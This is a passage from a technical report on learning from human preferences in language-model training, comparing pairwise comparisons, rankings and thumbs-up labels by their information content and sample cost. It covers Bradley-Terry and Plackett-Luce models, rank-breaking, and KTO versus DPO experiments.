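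In the other, the reference policy writes one of the responses. The example has scores of 0, $R$ and $R-2$, and the reference policy almost always produces the worst response. The current policy's responses then win almost every comparison, so raters' choices barely distinguish the two good responses. If the reference policy produces the good responses rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the loss stays at or above 0.01 for up to $e^R/2$ rounds. These guarantees of failure are weak, but a better analysis of the same algorithms cannot remove the delay.

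Li and Yan's own method compares responses from two successive policies and measures uncertainty relative to the current policy. Its regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ for $\beta = 0.1$, and depends only polynomially on the reward range. The proof covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the bound grows with the length of that list, which would be very long for real text.

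Lee and colleagues also cover rankings, but for pairs their bound on the final policy's loss is, up to logarithms and powers of $B$,

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2T}} + \frac{d^2 e^{6B}}{T},$$

where all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. The proof separates out a set of warm-up rounds, in which the score gap between some pair of responses is still very uncertain. In the remaining rounds, the estimates are good enough that the chosen response is within one point of the best. The logistic function is steep there, so errors in win rates convert into rewards at a modest cost. The exponential factor enters only through the number of warm-up rounds.

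The bound therefore still contains the factor $e^{6B}$, but in a term that shrinks faster as $T$ grows. That term becomes the smaller one only after about $2d^2e^{12B}$ comparisons. With 10 features, this is 33 million comparisons if scores lie between −1 and 1, and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ if they lie between −2.5 and 2.5. Lee and colleagues say that most existing algorithms could use their analysis without modification, but the regret theorem they prove in support is for a new selection rule, which pairs the response that currently looks best with the most informative alternative.

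The two positions are compatible. Lee and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of learning needs no exponential factor, while Li and Yan prove that some earlier algorithms can perform badly for an exponentially long time before that rate applies. The early period matters more for a developer with a limited budget. Not all algorithms have this exponentially long early period, since SE-POPO and Li and Yan's method both avoid the exponential factor under their own assumptions.

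Bounds for simpler methods still contain a related exponential factor. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that online training needs no exploration bonus. Sampling from the best policy under the current reward estimate gives regret that grows only logarithmically with $T$, but the bound includes a factor exponential in $\eta$, the inverse of the KL strength $\beta$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the bound's dependence on a measure of how complex the reward functions are but keeps a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, which is about 485 million when $\beta = 0.1$.

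### Turning preferences back into rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms expect a numerical reward after each attempt. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to supply one from comparisons, so that existing algorithms can run unchanged. Their interface stores one fixed attempt, produced by a random policy, and a set of reward functions that fit the judgments so far. When the algorithm requests a reward for a new attempt, the interface does one of two things:

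- If all the stored reward functions nearly agree on how the new attempt compares with the fixed one, it returns that score gap without consulting anyone.
- Otherwise, people compare the two attempts many times. The interface converts the win rate into a score gap and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards, but it can need far more human judgments, partly because every comparison uses the same weak opponent. The number of judgments is on the order of $d^2/(\alpha^2 g^2)$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the reward functions, $g$ is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link, the function that turns score gaps into win rates. Under Bradley-Terry, $\alpha$ is the same worst-case information as $\gamma$, so a range of 5 requires about 1,400 times as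 many judgments as a range near zero.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the learner must know the link. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C. A different link could assign gaps of 1 and 3 to the same win rates. Suppose an agent then chooses between an action that always leads to B and a risky one that leads to A 70% of the time and to C otherwise. The risky action's average reward is 0.1 higher if the gaps are 1 and 2, but 0.2 lower if they are 1 and 3. More comparisons of A, B and C would not show which gaps are right. Picking the best of several finished responses avoids this problem because it requires only their order.

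### What weaker assumptions cost

Estimating win rates doesn't require the logistic formula. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) replaces it with strong stochastic transitivity, the assumption that the items have an order and that a higher item beats any third item at least as often as a lower item does. This assumption permits both Thurstone's handwriting specimens and the choices between bicycles and a pony, which Bradley-Terry can't fit, but it rules out cycles. The paper cites an experimental study that rejected all the standard formulas it tested and found that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

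Suppose raters compare every pair of $n$ items once. Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible worst-case mean squared error in the estimated win rates lies between constant multiples of $1/n$ and $(\log n)^2/n$. Bradley-Terry also achieves about $1/n$, so dropping its formula increases the error by at most a factor of about $(\log n)^2$. These error rates don't depend on the reward range because the target is win rates rather than scores.

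The main drawback of the estimator behind this result is the computation it needs. It searches over all possible orders, and 100 items have about $10^{158}$ of them. A practical alternative keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of results, and its mean squared error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 takes about 100 comparisons per item with the first estimator and 10,000 with the practical one.

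The benefit disappears under a still weaker assumption, weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the higher-ranked item wins more than half the time. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is then almost as large as with no assumption at all, so knowing that preferences contain no cycles does little to reduce the data needed to estimate win rates. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) allows cycles and assumes instead that the table of win rates is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few numbers per item explain most of it. Its error bounds don't require the items to have an order.

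Shah and colleagues use four cars to illustrate misspecification. Buyers always choose a car that is much more fuel-efficient, and otherwise they decide by comfort. The resulting win rates are:

| Comparison | First car wins |
|---|---|
| Car 1 against car 2 | 75% |
| Car 3 against car 4 | 62.5% |
| Car 1 against car 3 | 87.5% |
| Car 2 against car 4 | 100% |

If each car had one score, the first two rows would imply $s_1 - s_2 > s_3 - s_4$. Rearranging gives $s_1 - s_3 > s_2 - s_4$, so car 1 should beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. The last two rows show the opposite, so no link fits the table. Text raters could behave similarly if they reject any answer with a serious factual error and otherwise judge by style. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of items from four up, some tables with a consistent order stay at least a fixed distance from every model with one score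 per item. In simulations on such tables, the error of a fitted Thurstone model levelled off, while the error of the practical alternative kept falling.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to rank language models without assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula holds. The analyst first decides what the ranking should measure, such as each model's average win rate. Any machine learning method can then predict the win rates, and a correction term compensates for its errors so that the confidence intervals are valid. The ranking can also use Bradley-Terry scores, but these depend on log-odds. Converting a win rate $p$ into log-odds magnifies its error by $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, so lopsided pairs again need more comparisons. Average win rates avoid this conversion. The method ranks a fixed list of models, which is easier than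 scoring responses that nobody has judged.

### Response times

A rater's decision time could reveal the size of a gap when the choice itself no longer does. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, evidence follows a random walk that drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two thresholds. If the drift equals the score gap $g$, and the thresholds are half a unit away on either side, the choice follows Bradley-Terry exactly. The average decision time is

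$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{2g}.$$

This expression also equals the Fisher information in the choice and the time together. The number of judgments needed for a standard error of 0.5 is then:

| True gap | Choice only | Choice and time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | about 600 | about 41 |
| 10 | about 88,000 | 80 |

Decision times add no information when the two responses are equally good. When the reward gap is large, they remove the exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed, because decisions keep getting faster as the gap widens, even after the win rate has almost reached 100%.

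This calculation assumes that the thresholds are known and that the recorded time covers only the decision. In practice, raters differ in how cautious they are, and they get distracted. Reading a long answer takes far longer than deciding, so decision time would be much easier to measure with short texts or images.

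## Do rankings teach more than pairs?

A ranking of several responses gives more information than one pairwise comparison, but less than the number of pairs in it suggests. Under Plackett-Luce, a ranking of four equally good responses contains six pairs but gives only as much information as about 3.8 random pairs. Naming only the best of several equally good responses gives less information than two pairs, however long the list. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little of its information, and experiments haven't shown that fitting whole rankings trains better models.

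### The information in one ranking

Fisher information, which the previous section used for pairs, also works for rankings. Suppose $K$ responses have equal scores, and the scores then change by small amounts $v_1, \dots, v_K$. Under Plackett-Luce, the information that one pick from a list gives about this change is the variance of the $v_i$ in the list, with each $v_i$ weighted by its response's chance of being picked. Because the scores start equal, that chance is $1/m$ in a list of $m$ responses.

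Let $S^2$ be the sample variance of the $v_i$ over all $K$ responses. The weighted variance for a random pair is $(v_i - v_j)^2/4$, which averages $S^2/2$. The average for $m$ random responses is $(1 - 1/m)S^2$, so one pick from $m$ responses is worth $2(1 - 1/m)$ random pairs.

A full ranking is a series of picks from $K$ responses, then $K-1$, and so on down to two. Because the scores are equal, the responses left at each step are a random subset, so we can add up the same formula:

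$$2\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big) = 2(K - H_K), \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K.$$

| Responses in the list | Pairs in the ranking | Value of the full ranking, in random pairs | Value of naming only the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.78 |

The pairs in a ranking carry overlapping information. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, A must also be above C, so the pair of A and C adds nothing. Each extra response in a long list adds almost two pairs' worth of information, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length.

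When scores differ, some picks become predictable and carry less information. But a ranking always compares the closest responses with each other. In the previous section's example, A, B and C had scores of 10, 8 and 0, and measuring the gap between A and B through comparisons with C took about 41,000 judgments. About 10 rankings of all three would measure it equally well, because the first pick is in effect a direct comparison of A with B.

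### Naming the best, or the best few

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove a matching result about the number of judgments. A learner has $n$ items and in each round chooses $k$ of them to show. It must find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an item that beats the best one more than $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$ of the time. If each round reveals only the winner, the number of rounds needed is on the order of

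$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

which is the same as for pairs and doesn't depend on $k$. Each list tests more items at once, but each item also faces more competition for first place, and the two effects cancel. If each round reveals the best $m$ items in order, the lower limit on the number of rounds falls by a factor of $m$, and their algorithms reach it up to logarithmic factors. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), Saha and Gopalan find the same pattern when the goal is to rank all $n$ items.

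These results describe the hardest cases. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) shows that long lists help more when one item is clearly the best. If the items' worths (the exponentials of their scores) are scaled so that the best item has a worth of 1, the number of rounds needed with winner-only judgments is proportional to the sum of the $k$ largest worths, divided by $k$. If every other item has a worth of 0.01, this factor is 0.505 for pairs and 0.109 for lists of ten, so lists of ten need about a fifth as many rounds. If the other items have worths of 0.99, the factor is about 0.99 in both cases.

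The 2019 algorithm also shows how a learner can choose its lists:

1. Find one item that is probably close to the best.
2. Divide the remaining items into groups of $k-1$ and add the good item to every group.
3. Collect winners from each group, and drop items that win too rarely relative to the good item.
4. Repeat with a stricter standard until one item is left.

Every group contains the same reference item, so the learner can compare items that never appeared together. This relies on the odds between an item and the reference not depending on the rest of the group, an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

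### Fit the whole ranking, or split it into pairs?

Developers can fit a reward model to rankings with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood or with rank-breaking, which treats the pairs in each ranking as independent comparisons. OpenAI used rank-breaking for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods recover the true weights of a linear reward as the data grow, provided the rankings follow Plackett-Luce. With enough data, the full likelihood gives estimates with lower variance.

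For equally good responses, we can calculate how much rank-breaking loses. In a random ranking of $K$ responses, the number of rivals that a response beats has a variance of $(K^2-1)/12$. If the comparisons were independent, the variance would be only $(K-1)/4$, smaller by a factor of $(K+1)/3$. Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the value of a split ranking in random pairs:

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}.$$

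Rank-breaking extracts as much information as 3.6 independent pairs from a ranking of four responses and 10.8 from a ranking of nine, compared with 3.83 and 12.3 for the full likelihood. It therefore keeps 94% and 88% of the information, and the share falls towards 75% for very long lists. Treating the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent judgments when calculating uncertainty would be a more serious mistake, because the confidence intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

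Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on simulated rankings of four and nine items, with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for nine items than for four. The simulated rankings followed Plackett-Luce exactly, which is the most favourable case for the full likelihood.

Their guarantees for limited data suggest the opposite. The error bound for the full likelihood grows with $K^2$, so it is about 20 times as large for rankings of nine as for pairs. The bound for rank-breaking doesn't contain $K$, so neither bound shows any benefit from longer lists. Zhu and colleagues think the first bound grows with $K$ because the proof is loose.

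Rank-breaking has another advantage when Plackett-Luce is wrong. Suppose annotators are evenly split between responses A and B, and the list also contains a near-copy of B. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to the copy, so A comes first in half the rankings and last in the other half. The order of B and its copy is random. The fitted scores are then:

| Data and method | A's score minus B's |
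|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 0 |
| Full rankings, rank-breaking | 0 |
| Full rankings, full likelihood | −0.25 |
| Best of three only | 0.69 |

Rank-breaking recovers the correct gap of 0 because it uses only how often each response ranks above each other response. The full likelihood and the winner-only fit both assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the near-copy violates. But rank-breaking discards information that could separate different types of annotators.

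### Guarantees that improve with longer lists

Lee and colleagues proved a guarantee for online training that improves as the list gets longer. For each prompt, their algorithm, M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization), starts with the pair of responses whose comparison would be most informative. It then adds whichever response most increases the average uncertainty in the list, and stops when the list is full or any addition would lower the average.

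With $d$ features and $T$ rankings of $K$ responses each, the final policy's loss of reward is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

plus the faster-shrinking term described in the previous section. By this formula, lists of eight need a quarter as many rankings as pairs do. Earlier bounds for ranking data grew with $K^2$ or $K^3$.

Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. The bounds therefore differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or a factor of $K$ in the number of rankings. The true rate is probably closer to $d/\sqrt{KT}$. A ranking is a series of $K-1$ picks, and if the features have limited length, no pick can carry more information than the most informative pair within that limit. A ranking therefore can't carry more information than $K-1$ such pairs, while the lower bound would allow a gain proportional to $K^2$.

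The faster-shrinking term delays the benefit of longer lists. This term is $d^2e^{6B}/T$ with rank-breaking, the same as for pairs, and $K^4$ times larger with the full likelihood. For lists of five with 10 features and scores between −1 and 1, the term that improves with $K$ becomes the larger one only after about 81 million rankings with rank-breaking, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ with the full likelihood.

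Wang and colleagues had already reduced the number of queries by a factor of about $K$ in 2023, although Lee and colleagues present their own result as the first of its kind for preference-based reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used the fact that, under Plackett-Luce, pairs with no response in common give independent results. A list containing five copies of A and five copies of B therefore yields five independent comparisons of A with B. They suspect that this gain is an artifact of the model. A real annotator would notice that the copies are identical and form one opinion about A and B, so the list would be worth about one comparison. M-AUPO's guarantee doesn't depend on putting copies in the list.

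In simulations with five features and 100 possible responses per prompt, M-AUPO's loss fell as the maximum list length rose from 2 to 10. Lee and colleagues also compared it with three other ways of choosing what to show. The loss after 200 rounds was:

| What the annotator judged | Full likelihood | Rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of up to five, chosen by M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Random lists of five | 0.08 | 0.07 |
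| Lists of five, chosen by DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Pairs of the current best response and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |

DopeWolfe, an earlier method, treats each prompt separately, so it can't use what it has learned from other prompts. Its poor result shows that a long list doesn't make up for choosing its items badly.

Rank-breaking did better in every row, but this is weak evidence that it is the better way to fit a ranking. In the last row the annotator judged only pairs, where both methods minimise the same loss, and the results still differed by 0.01. The difference for random lists is no larger. M-AUPO shows a bigger difference, but there the fitting method also affects which lists the algorithm chooses. With the full likelihood, M-AUPO must average over possible rankings to measure a list's uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues attribute the worse result with this method to errors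 in approximating that average.

They also tested lists of three on two collections of real questions and answers, TREC-DL and Nectar. A two-billion-parameter language model supplied 2,048 features for each answer, and a separate reward model served as the annotator. After 20,000 rounds, choosing the answers with M-AUPO had reduced the loss more than adding a third answer at random. The rescaled losses on Nectar were 0.21 for pairs, 0.21 for random lists and 0.17 for lists chosen by M-AUPO. On TREC-DL they were 0.33, 0.29 and 0.22.

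All these comparisons give rankings and pairs the same number of rounds, but rankings require more reading. An annotator who ranks five responses in each of 200 rounds reads 1,000 responses, while one who judges pairs reads 400.

### Training models on ranked lists

Starling-7B is a prominent example of a chat model trained with ranked lists. Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, who worked on the comparison of estimators, also worked on Starling, which Hugging Face's *Starling RM 34B* dates to November 2023. Its dataset, Nectar, has seven responses, ranked by an AI system, for each of 183,000 prompts. The Decoder reports this as 3.8 million pairwise comparisons. If the seven responses were equally good, each ranking would be worth 8.8 random pairs, and the whole dataset would be worth about 1.6 million random pairs.

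According to PromptLayer's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the developers fitted the reward model with a maximum likelihood estimator for lists of $K$ responses. Analytics Vidhya's *Starling-7B* reports that training raised the language model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.81 to 8.09. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, rose from 88.5% to 92.0%. These figures only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show whether the same rankings split into pairs would have worked as well.

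Later work has extended direct training to other kinds of lists. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains Llama 3-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Mistral-7B on ranked choices and reports improvements on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The paper highlights a version based on a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it departs from one central order. It performed well with both pairs and ranked choices, so longer lists alone can't explain its success.

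*Mult-DPO* (2026) handles lists without a complete order. A recommender system's data may show which items a user liked, but not which one they liked most. The method starts by adding up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all rankings that put the liked items first. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the user liked A and B. The matching rankings are ABC and BAC, with probabilities of 0.486 and 0.216, so the user's choice has a probability of 0.702. Treating the choice as two separate comparisons, A over C and B over C, would give 0.644.

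A direct test of lists against pairs comes from robotics. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm using judgments from GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images. It compared pictures of the robot's progress, either in pairs or in lists of three, four or five. Every method in the table used four queries in each of 182 training rounds, 728 in total. The figures are average success rates over five runs:

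| Judgments and method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, rank-breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, rank-breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, rank-breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% |
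| Oracle (true reward) | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The results show no comparable advantage for rankings of five over pairs, even though such a ranking should carry about five times as much information. Pairs gave an average success rate of 55% over the three tasks, while the six ranking methods averaged between 45% and 60%. On Drawer Open, pairs already did as well as the true reward, so rankings had no room to help, but the other two tasks left room for improvement.

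Katkuri and colleagues treat the full likelihood's 26% to 7% lead on Button Press with lists of five as evidence in its favor. That was the only one of nine matched comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.41. With five runs per method and standard errors as large as 22 percentage points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

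Another experiment on Drawer Open used only one ranking of three per round. The success rate was 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with rank-breaking, compared with 89% for pairs at four queries per round. The single rankings used 546 pictures in total and the pairs used 1,456, so this experiment doesn't show which format works better for the same effort.

### What a ranking costs the annotator

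Annotators who rank a list read the prompt and each response once, which saves time compared with judging separate pairs. But sorting four responses takes about 4.7 pairwise decisions on average, even with the most efficient method, and sorting nine takes at least 18.5. A ranking of four responses is worth only 3.8 random pairs, and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3. Since ranking takes more decisions than judging the equivalent number of random pairs, the time saved must come from reading.

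Suppose that the prompt takes as long to read as one response. The table shows how much information an annotator produces per hour by ranking equally good responses, relative to judging pairs that each have a new prompt:

| Time per decision | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Same as reading one response | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Five times as long as reading one response | 1.1 times | 0.96 times |

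Rankings save the most time when responses are long and easy to compare. In this calculation, picking only the best of four produces 10% less information per hour than comparing pairs, even if decisions take no time, because the annotator reads four responses and reports only one winner.

The calculation also assumes that annotators rank a long list as carefully as a pair. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological research on the limits of human memory, including a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at once. The longest lists for InstructGPT had nine. The experiments described above can't show how well people rank such lists, because the judgments came from simulations or AI models.

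Careless ranking near the bottom of a list could do considerable damage. In a ranking of nine equally good responses, 44% of the information comes from the order of the last five. The full likelihood is also especially sensitive to the bottom places. When all nine scores are equal, as they might be at the start of training, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's score is 1 minus the sum of the response's chances of being picked at each step. This is $1 - \tfrac19 = 0.89$ for the first response, 0.76 for the second, and −0.83 and −1.83 for the last two. Swapping the last two responses therefore changes their gradients eight times as much as swapping the first two. Under rank-breaking, both swaps have the same effect.

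Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pick the best response as Plackett-Luce predicts, but then lose interest and order the other two at random. The table below shows the fits with unlimited data. Its last column shows how often a policy produces C after training with $\beta = 1$ from a reference policy that produces all three equally often.

| Method | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | How often the policy produces C |
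|---|---|---|---|
| First pick only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Rank-breaking | 0.93 | 0.34 | 17% |
| Full likelihood | 0.93 | 0.21 | 19% |

The random order makes B and C look nearly equal. It barely affects A's lead over B, but it doubles how often the policy produces the worst response. More rankings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, while using only the first pick would.

A compromise is to keep the picks that annotators make carefully and ignore the order of the rest. With nine equally good responses, the first four picks are worth 6.9 random pairs, or 56% of what the full ranking is worth. Annotators could then stop after naming their top four, which would save them from sorting the other five.

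## Can thumbs up and down replace comparisons?

Thumbs up and down can train a useful model, but no experiment has shown that they can replace comparisons in general. The KTO paper reported better results for KTO than for DPO, but its labels came from preference data that the researchers had split into single responses. In later tests with tuned settings, losses that treat each response separately matched pairwise losses on easy tasks and did worse on harder ones. Thumbs up and down are most attractive when a product shows users one response at a time.

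### What a thumbs up measures

A thumbs up depends on both the response and the rater's standard. In a simple model, the probability that a rater gives a thumbs up is $\sigma(s - t)$, where $s$ is the response's score and $t$ is the rater's threshold for that prompt. A thumbs up is then like a Bradley-Terry win against an imaginary response with score $t$.

Thresholds vary between people and between prompts. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. A strict rater with a threshold of 3 approves of A 27% of the time, and a lenient rater with a threshold of 0 approves of B 73% of the time. B then looks 2 points better than A, although it is 1 point worse. If either rater compared the two directly, the threshold would cancel out and A would win 73% of the time.

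The threshold also cancels if one person rates both responses by the same standard. When exactly one of them gets a thumbs up, the probability that it is A is

$$\frac{\sigma(s_A - t)\,\sigma(t - s_B)}{\sigma(s_A - t)\,\sigma(t - s_B) + \sigma(s_B - t)\,\sigma(t - s_A)} = \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A product that shows one response per prompt never collects such pairs of labels.

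Even with a known, constant threshold, the information from a thumbs up or down depends on how far the responses are from that threshold. The table shows how many judgments are needed to measure the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.5.

| Scores relative to the threshold | Comparisons | Thumbs, half for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the threshold | 16 | 64 |
| A 1 above, B 1 below | 38 | 81 |
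| A 5 above, B 3 above | 38 | about 1,400 |
| A 5 above, B 5 below | about 88,000 | about 2,400 |

Comparisons are far better at separating two good responses. Thumbs are better when one response is clearly acceptable and the other clearly isn't, because the threshold for a thumbs up acts like a third response whose quality lies between the two. A comparison requires reading two responses and a thumbs rating only one, so the fourfold difference in the first row means that thumbs need twice as much reading.

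The main argument for thumbs up and down is that they are easier to collect than comparisons. Users can rate an answer they wanted anyway, and the product doesn't have to generate a second one. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO expecting that more labels would make up for the weaker signal in each.

Stating the standard explicitly can reduce differences between raters. *RLBFF* (2025) does this with yes-or-no labels for named principles. For the principle of helpfulness, a response gets a "yes" only if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful.

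### When most responses are good

Training a policy directly on thumbs up and down is also difficult because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so it can't make every response to a prompt more likely than the reference policy does.

Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often, and people approve of A 95% of the time and B 88% of the time. These rates correspond to scores of 3 and 2 above the threshold. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces A 73% of the time, and DPO would learn this from comparisons. A classifier that predicts approval from the policy's implicit reward would need implicit rewards of 3 and 2, which is impossible because both responses would have to become more likely. The best-fitting policy produces A only 53% of the time. KTO with equal weights and a reference point of zero gives 54%, and more labels wouldn't change either result.

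A separate reward model avoids the problem because it can give both responses high scores, and only the gap between them affects the policy. The problem also doesn't arise in this form when researchers split pairs into single labels, because every prompt then has equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses.

### The KTO experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They combined three preference datasets and, for KTO, split each pair into two separately labeled answers. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against preferred responses from the data.

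After supervised training on good responses, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without that stage, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models (significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters) but not on the Pythia models. DPO models that skipped supervised training wrote much longer responses and sometimes invented whole conversations. KTO's lead without supervised training therefore comes partly from comparing it with a way of using DPO that developers would normally avoid.

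The largest gains came from a second experiment, which used the same Zephyr model and UltraFeedback data as the tests of KTO's design:

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
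| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended answers) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K and still led by 10 points with half the data. But DPO barely changed the model's scores on any of these tests, which suggests that its settings didn't suit this dataset.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested unbalanced data by discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, they gave each desirable example 13.3 times as much weight as each undesirable one, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset. This shows that KTO tolerates imbalance, but it is weaker evidence about data efficiency, because all the undesirable examples remained and the total fell by only 45%. A fair test would also train DPO on fewer pairs. Giving desirable examples more total weight than undesirable ones, in a ratio of 4 to 3,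 worked best on these datasets, while equal totals worked best on UltraFeedback.

In a third experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations with several responses to many prompts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to those in the dataset 60.0% of the time. It preferred the KTO model's answers 65.2% of the time after training on all the responses, and 63.1% after training on one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Each figure has a 90% interval of almost four points in either direction, so neither lead over DPO is statistically clear. Human judges made 214 comparisons for each model and preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a larger difference that is significant at the 5% level.

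### Why did KTO do well?

The data format can't explain KTO's lead over DPO on the same judgments, because splitting pairs only removes information. Training on one response per prompt doesn't fully imitate real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A response counted as desirable because it had beaten another response to the same prompt, and that comparison cancelled out the prompt's difficulty and the rater's threshold before the researchers discarded the losing response.

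The shape of the loss is a more likely cause, since KTO lost most of its lead on GSM8K and all of it on BBH when it used DPO's concave curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, so KTO isn't the only loss that can learn from such simple labels. The psychology of prospect theory explains little, since KTO's default settings include neither loss aversion nor distorted probabilities.

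Learning rates make the comparison harder to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally used DPO's default rate for both methods, but found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's best rate. Sharing a rate should have put KTO at a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain KTO's lead. However, the default may not be DPO's best rate on a new dataset.

### Comparisons with tuned settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared four pairwise losses with four that they class as pointwise, meaning that the loss pushes each response's score up or down regardless of the gap between the two scores. They trained all eight methods on the same pairs and tuned each one separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

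| Loss | Type | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 87.2% |

The figures are win rates on ArenaHard, a test of difficult open-ended prompts, and on summaries of Reddit posts. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on ArenaHard, both for the model, which scored 2.6% before preference training, and for Mistral-7B. The type of loss made little difference on the easier summaries, and little consistent difference when the 3B model trained on harder, more varied prompts.

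KTO wasn't among the eight, but APO-Zero was, and its loss is, apart from a constant, the KTO loss on a split pair with equal weights and a reference point of zero. APO-Zero was the best pointwise method on ArenaHard, and its confidence interval overlapped with DPO's. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general advantage for KTO-like losses, but it doesn't show that standard KTO would do worse than DPO.

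Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Even after the policy ranks two responses correctly, a pointwise loss keeps changing their scores and can shift the average score for the prompt. A pairwise loss is unaffected by such shifts. If so, the waste matters most at intermediate difficulty, where the model has enough capacity to make the shift but then too little left for hard examples. Small controlled experiments support this explanation. The results apply to developers who already have pairs, since a pointwise loss doesn't use some of the information they have paid for.

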